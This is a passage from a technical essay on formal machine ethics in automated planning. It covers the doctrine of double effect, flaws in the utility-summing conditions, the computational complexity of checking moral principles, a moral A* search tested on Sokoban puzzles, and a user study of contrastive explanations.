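This test also raises false alarms. Suppose a robot sends a nurse to carry a patient out of a smoke-filled ward, and she hurts her back on the way. The rescue couldn't happen without her, so the test counts her injury as a means, although the injury did nothing to help. Quinn's criterion seems to have the same problem, but he requires only a greater benefit in such cases, which a rescue would easily provide. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call their definition "far from perfect".

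The planning tasks of Lindner and colleagues contain variables and values but no people, so they can't express either idea. An extension could build on work from 2018, in which Lindner and Martin Mose Bentzen formalised Kant's rule against treating people merely as means, using models that represent the people an action affects. But an extension can't be expected to settle the closeness problem, which remains open in philosophy. *Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?* surveys versions of the objection and argues that the strongest may be a dilemma that nobody has solved.

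### Counting people who were never in danger

Condition 5 is meant to ensure that a plan does more good than harm. However, it adds up the value of the whole final state, including facts that the plan had nothing to do with.

In a reversed version of the classical trolley case, the trolley is heading for one man, and pulling the lever would divert it towards five. The bystander's goal is to save the one. After pulling, the total is 1 − 5 = −4, so condition 5 correctly forbids it. But if ten more people are standing safely nearby, each worth 1 while alive, the total after pulling rises to 6 and condition 5 is met. The other four conditions also hold, because the act is neutral, the only goal is good, and the deaths of the five are not a means of saving the one, so double effect permits killing five people to save one because ten others are alive.

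The error also works in the other direction. If the model includes a distant famine worth −100, no bystander may pull the lever to save five people. The verdict therefore depends on how much of the world the modeller happens to include. The utilitarian principle doesn't have this problem, because facts that no action can change add the same amount to every final state, so they don't affect the comparison.

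Govindarajulu and Bringsjord count only the facts that an action starts or ends, so bystanders who are in no danger don't affect the result. They also require the net benefit to exceed a positive threshold, which they set at 0.5 in their simulations. But a death that an action prevents is neither a fact it starts nor one it ends. On a literal reading, saving people by diverting a trolley would therefore add nothing to the net benefit. They simulated each case with and without the action, so in practice they may have compared the two outcomes.

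A comparison of that kind would also repair condition 5:

u(sₙ) − u(s_ε) > 0, where s_ε is the final state after doing nothing

In the reversed case, pulling leads to 6 and doing nothing to 14, so the difference is −8 and pulling fails. In the original case, the difference is 4 − (−4) = 8 and pulling passes. The bystanders and the famine cancel out in the subtraction.

The abstract of the 2020 journal article, on Lindner's publications page, mentions no change to condition 5 or to the definition of means. In their 2022 paper, Krarup and colleagues, including Lindner, still calculated a plan's moral value by adding up the values of everything in its final state. This is not a problem there, because they used the sums only to compare plans.

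### Whether intentions matter

Suppose the man on the sidetrack is the bystander's rival, and the bystander wants both to save the five and to see him dead. The goal then includes "man = dead", so pulling the lever fails condition 3. A bystander who wants only to save the five may pull the lever, even though the action and its effects are the same.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord accept this kind of result. They imagine two self-driving cars that must each hit either a human or a dog, and both hit the dog. One car has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so when it can, so its action violates double effect, while the other car's does not. They therefore argue that no one can verify that a system complies without access to its intentions. Knowing its utilities isn't enough, because an agent can value an outcome without intending it, as most people do with winning a million dollars.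 The check is easy for a planner, which has an explicit goal, but would be impossible for a system that reveals only its inputs and outputs.

Critics think intention is the wrong thing to check. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon considers the appeal of double effect illusory. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises this view, a bad intention can show what is wrong with an agent's reasoning, but it doesn't make an otherwise permissible act impermissible. The rival's enemy would then be a bad person doing something permissible.

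Defenders of double effect can compare two bombers. One kills civilians to break the enemy's morale, and the other attacks a military target, knowing that the same number of civilians will die. Many people judge only the first to be wrong, and the number of deaths can't explain the difference. In experiments on trolley cases, participants' choices also fit double effect, whatever their background. But pushing a man in front of the trolley differs from pulling a lever to divert it in how the harm comes about as well as in what the agent intends, so these results are weak evidence that intention itself makes the difference.

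Moschella argues that many critics, including Scanlon, misunderstand the doctrine because they detach it from the moral theory in which it developed. Any principle will look arbitrary when isolated this way. If that is right, the same problem may affect software that offers double effect as one option among six, without the theory that explains which acts are bad in themselves and which harms are grave enough to matter.

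Frugé (2019), in *Possible intentions and the doctrine of double effect*, notes that many people find it absurd for an act's permissibility to depend on the agent's actual intention, and takes an intermediate position based on possible intentions. A planner could apply this by checking whether any acceptable goal would make the same actions permissible. It would then be permissible for the rival's enemy to pull the lever, because someone could do so with the goal of saving the five. Pushing the man would remain impermissible in the original footbridge model, where the survival of the five is the only good fact in the final state and his death is the means to it.

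## What checking costs, and what was built on it

A program can apply all six definitions, but some require far more computation than others. The deontological check requires examining each action once, while the utilitarian check may take impractically long even for a one-step plan.

### Three levels of difficulty

Complexity theory classifies problems by how fast the work grows as the input gets larger. Here the input is the planning task, the moral values and the plan. Lindner and colleagues place the six checks in three classes:

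- A problem is solvable in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, such as its square.
- A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has a short proof that a program can verify in polynomial time. Finding the proof may take much longer.
- A problem is in PSPACE if a program can solve it with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs.

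A problem is "complete" for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Most computer scientists believe no polynomial-time method exists for co-NP-complete or PSPACE-complete problems.

| Principle | Cost of the check | What would prove a plan impermissible |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological | polynomial time | an action with a negative value |
| Do-no-harm | co-NP-complete | a harm, and a sub-plan that avoids it |
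| Do-no-instrumental-harm | co-NP-complete | a harm, and a set of actions that no longer achieve the goal once they lack that effect |
| Double effect | co-NP-complete | the same, or the failure of any other condition |
| Utilitarian | PSPACE-complete | a better state, and a way to reach it |
| Asimovian | PSPACE-complete | a harm, and an alternative plan that avoids it |

Under do-no-harm, a program that has the right sub-plan only needs to run it and check the final state. But a 20-step plan has 1,048,576 sub-plans, counting the plan itself, and each further step doubles the number. The means test also requires trying many combinations of deletions, though often far fewer, because only the actions that produce the harm matter. If two of the 20 steps produce it, there are three deletions to try.

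The utilitarian and Asimovian checks have to consider every sequence of actions open to the agent, and a proof that a plan is impermissible may be very long. Twenty yes-or-no variables allow 1,048,576 states, and the shortest route to a better state can pass through nearly all of them. Memory is less of a problem because the procedure of Lindner and colleagues guesses a better state and then a route to it, one action at a time, so it never stores the whole route. A standard theorem turns this into a procedure that doesn't guess and still needs only polynomial memory.

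### Why the utilitarian check is as hard as planning

To prove a problem hard, one shows that a method for solving it would also solve another problem already known to be hard. For the utilitarian check, the other problem is whether a planning task has any plan at all, which is PSPACE-complete. The proof takes an arbitrary planning task Π and changes it as follows:

1. Add two variables, g₁ and g₂, which are both false at the start.
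2. Add an action a₁ that has no precondition and makes g₁ true.
3. Add an action a₂ that makes g₂ true, with the goal of Π as its precondition.
4. Make "g₁ = true" the new goal. Give "g₁ = true" and "g₂ = true" the value 1 each, and everything else 0.

The plan to check is ⟨a₁⟩, which ends in a state worth 1. Any better state is worth 2, and the agent can reach one only by performing a₂, which requires reaching the goal of Π first. So ⟨a₁⟩ is impermissible exactly when Π has a plan, and a fast utilitarian checker would also quickly determine whether any given planning task is solvable.

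The Asimovian proof is similar. It starts from a task with a single goal fact, gives the value −1 to that fact's being false, and checks the plan of doing nothing. If the goal doesn't already hold, doing nothing is impermissible exactly when some plan would achieve it. (One sentence of the published proof has this the wrong way round.)

### Why the do-no-harm check is hard

The known hard problem here is 3SAT. A 3SAT formula is made of clauses with three parts each, such as "x or y or not z", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true.

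Lindner and colleagues translate the formula into a planning task. It has a variable vᵢ for each variable of the formula, a variable cⱼ for each clause, and two more, g and b. All are false at the start. The goal is "g = true", and the only fact with a moral value is "b = false", which is worth −1. The plan consists of these actions, in this order:

- V₁ to Vₙ, where Vᵢ makes vᵢ true.
- C₁ to Cₘ, where Cⱼ makes cⱼ true if at least one part of clause j holds.
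- G, which makes g true, and also makes b true if all the clause variables are true.
- B, which makes b false.

The full plan ends with b false, so its final state contains the harm. A sub-plan avoids the harm only if it omits B and if G has made b true. Since vᵢ stays false without Vᵢ, choosing which V actions to omit sets the truth values of the variables. The harm is therefore avoidable exactly when some choice of truth values satisfies the formula.

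One example is the formula "(v₁ or v₂) and (not v₁ or not v₂)", which uses two-part clauses to keep it short. The full plan makes both variables true, so the second clause fails and G leaves b false. If V₁ and B are removed, only v₂ is true and both clauses hold. G then makes b true and nothing reverses it, so the plan is impermissible.

In both the 2018 and 2019 versions, G makes b *false*. This must be a slip, because no action would then make b true, the harm would be unavoidable, and every plan of this kind would pass.

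Lindner and colleagues only sketch the proof for the means test. It deletes an effect instead of leaving out an action, and the effects trigger exogenous events that set the variables. The proof for double effect is the same, except that the goal is worth 2. The total is then 2 − 1 = 1, so the plan meets every other condition and the verdict depends on the means test alone.

In the 3SAT construction, the harm is already present before the agent acts, because without such a harm the check needs no search. If the plan's final state contains no harm, the plan passes. If it contains a harm that would be absent had the agent done nothing, the empty sub-plan proves the plan impermissible. A checker has to search the other sub-plans only for harms that would also be there if the agent did nothing, so many everyday cases should be easy.

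### Whether a perfect moral machine is possible

Stenseke (2024), in *On the computational complexity of ethics*, concludes from results of this kind that "perfect moral machines are impossible". A perfect machine would always find exactly what its moral theory requires. For most theories, this involves problems that are intractable (no polynomial-time method solves them) or undecidable (no algorithm solves them).

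One of Stenseke's examples is choosing the best plan when an oracle instantly reveals the value of any plan and the agent can perform each action at most once. With four actions, the agent must query the oracle about 15 combinations, or 64 plans if order matters. With ten actions, the figures are 1,023 and 9,864,100. Real agents have no oracle, and they also face uncertainty, incomplete information and the strategies of other agents, which make their task harder still.

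Stenseke qualifies these results in several ways. They describe worst cases, and small inputs can stay manageable, as the four-action example shows. Some hard problems are hard only in one part of their input, which in the means test is the number of actions that produce the same harm. A polynomial-time method can also be too slow to use in practice, as one that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps would be.

The argument depends heavily on the word "perfect". Planning is itself PSPACE-complete, and planners are still useful. The argument implies that no machine can guarantee an exactly correct verdict in reasonable time on every problem, but it does not establish how well a robot with a dozen possible actions would do.

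One reply is that morality requires only permissible actions, not the best ones. Stenseke answers that someone would then have to justify where the threshold for permissibility lies. The results for do-no-harm suggest a second answer, because that principle doesn't require the best action, yet checking whether a plan satisfies it is still co-NP-complete.

Stenseke also doubts that deontology generally takes less computation than its rivals. Following rules takes little computation if someone supplies them, but the knowledge behind them may be vast. This applies to the deontological check, which is fast because the modeller has already labelled every action as good, neutral or bad.

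Published results seem to conflict on this point. In *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*, Stenseke and Balkenius report that the 2020 article found linear time sufficient for two kinds of deontology, act-based and goal-based. They contrast this with a 2005 analysis by C. J. Reynolds, in which both deontology and consequentialism needed exponential time in the worst case. Their own simulation suggests how rules can reduce computation. One program tried every action and compared the results each time a situation recurred. Another had to explore the actions first, but then stored the best one as a rule, and it reached equally good results with a twentieth of the computation.

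### Searching for permissible plans

A checker only accepts or rejects a plan. To find one that passes do-no-harm, Benninger modified A*, a standard search method that always extends the most promising unfinished plan next. A* ranks unfinished plans by g + h, where g is the cost so far and h an estimate of the remaining cost. Benninger added a moral penalty:

f(n) = g(n) + ω · g_moral(n) + h(n)

Here n is the point the search has reached, ω is a weight, and g_moral is the largest number of current harms that any one sub-plan would have avoided. The penalty postpones harmful plans without discarding them, since a later action may undo the harm. The program then runs the full do-no-harm check on every plan that reaches the goal.

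Benninger tried three ways of computing the penalty. The first approximates it by counting every harm in the current state, whoever caused it. The second runs every sub-plan from the beginning. The third is recursive. It stores the states in which the earlier sub-plans ended and extends each of them once with the new action and once with the empty action.

The test problems came from Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes crates onto marked squares. Benninger added a cat that the player can crush and, in some problems, a train that crashes if a crate is on the track. Each search had a one-hour time limit. The table gives search times in seconds with FF, a common method for estimating the remaining distance to the goal.

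| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Problem 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary A*, no moral check | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Penalty from all sub-plans | 0.429 | 0.767 | over 3,600 | over 3,600 |
| The same, stopping at the first avoidable harm | 0.015 | 0.679 | 0.254 | over 3,600 |
| Recursive penalty | 5.217 | 0.312 | over 3,600 | over 3,600 |
| Approximate penalty | 0.011 | 0.039 | 0.213 | 775 |
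| No penalty, only finished plans checked | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.629 | 809 |
| Plan cost, ordinary / permissible | 8 / 10 | 7 / 9 | 5 / 22 | 5 / 22 |

Ordinary A* found the lowest-cost plans, but they crashed the train in Problem 1 and killed the cat in the others. Every moral search that finished in time found a permissible plan.

Problem 4 adds an unpreventable train crash to the first time step of Problem 3. The crash leaves a harm in almost every later state, so there is almost always something to check. A permissible plan has a cost of 22 and has 4,194,304 sub-plans. Benninger calculated that a search computing the exact penalty would have to run at least 8,388,606 sub-plans, even if it never tried a wrong action.

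Checking only finished plans worked much better. In Problem 4, this method checked 5,619 plans and rejected all but the last. Most rejections were quick, because the cat would have lived if the player had done nothing. The approximate penalty also worked. It wrongly counted the unavoidable crash, but it did so in almost every state, so the ranking of plans stayed nearly the same.

The evidence is limited to four small puzzles from one game, but it suggests applying the exact moral test after the search for a plan rather than during it. A separate test also works on plans from any source, including a language model, as long as someone supplies the planning task and the moral values.

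Benninger also found a problem with the sub-plans. The planner turns "move right" into a separate action for every square. If a sub-plan leaves out the player's first move, the next move no longer applies, because the player isn't on the square where it starts. The program then skips one action after another, and a harm can look unavoidable although a small change of route would have prevented it. Rewriting the game so that "move right" works from any square fixed this in a small example, but translating the problem for the planner then took 32.9 seconds instead of 0.07, so Benninger ran the benchmarks on the original version. As with pushing the man off the bridge, the verdict can depend on how the modeller describes what happens.

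### Building the principles into the task

Krarup and colleagues avoid sub-plans altogether. They rewrite the planning task so that an ordinary planner can return only permissible plans:

- For the deontological principle, they remove every action with a negative value.
- For the utilitarian principle, they list the possible final states from best to worst and ask the planner to reach each in turn. If the first reachable state satisfies the original goal, the plan that leads there is permissible.
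- For do-no-harm, they add a marker to each harm. An action that produces the harm switches the marker on, and one that removes the harm switches it off. The goal then also requires that no harm is present at the end with its marker on.

The utilitarian version can still be slow, because n yes-or-no variables give 2ⁿ possible final states. The do-no-harm version adds only one variable per harm, because its simpler test of causation depends only on whether some action had the harm as an effect.

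The simpler test can be too strict. Suppose a care robot switches off a lamp that is already off, in the room of a patient who is afraid of the dark. The 2019 definition permits the plan because the room would have been dark anyway. The simpler test forbids it because "room = dark" is an effect of switching off the lamp. Here the simpler test's verdict is less plausible than the 2019 definition's, although it was more plausible in the case of the pond that the owner was going to drain.

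Krarup and colleagues consider only tasks without exogenous events or conditional effects. In these tasks, the simpler test at least detects every harm that the 2019 definition detects. Suppose a plan ends with a harm that one of its sub-plans avoids. If the harm was absent at the start, some action in the plan produced it. If it was present, some action removed it and a later one brought it back. Either way, an action had the harm as an effect.

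### Explaining the verdicts

Krarup and colleagues use the rewritten tasks to answer questions of the form "Why A rather than B?". If a user asks why the robot refrained from pulling the lever, the system looks for a plan that includes pulling and satisfies the chosen principle. If no such plan exists, it drops the principle, finds a plan that includes pulling, and explains how that plan violates the principle. Under do-no-harm, the answer is that refraining doesn't cause the five deaths, while pulling would cause the death of the one person.

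To find out whether such explanations help, they recruited 300 people online and analysed the answers of 245, after excluding anyone who took less than three minutes or more than thirty. (The group sizes they list add up to 242.) The six conditions combined three principles with two kinds of explanation. Participants read a robot's verdict on the classical trolley case and the reason for it. In half the conditions, the explanation was contrastive, meaning that it also covered the alternative. Participants then rated how likely the robot was to reach various verdicts on the footbridge case, regardless of their own views.

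The principle clearly affected participants' predictions. Those who had read the utilitarian explanation thought it more likely that the robot would approve of pushing than those who had read the deontological or do-no-harm explanation. The deontological and utilitarian robots had both permitted pulling, so the verdict alone can't account for the difference between those two groups.

The contrastive explanations had no statistically significant advantage. The two largest differences that Krarup and colleagues highlight had p-values of 0.065 and 0.07, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The researchers suggest that people may work out the contrast for themselves. With about 40 people in each group, the study could also have missed a small effect.

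The study is weaker evidence that people understood the principles in depth. Participants given the deontological explanation were told only that pulling a lever is not inherently bad, so they had to assume that the robot would consider pushing inherently bad. The deontological and do-no-harm principles also give the same verdicts on the footbridge case, so correct predictions couldn't show whether participants understood the difference between them.
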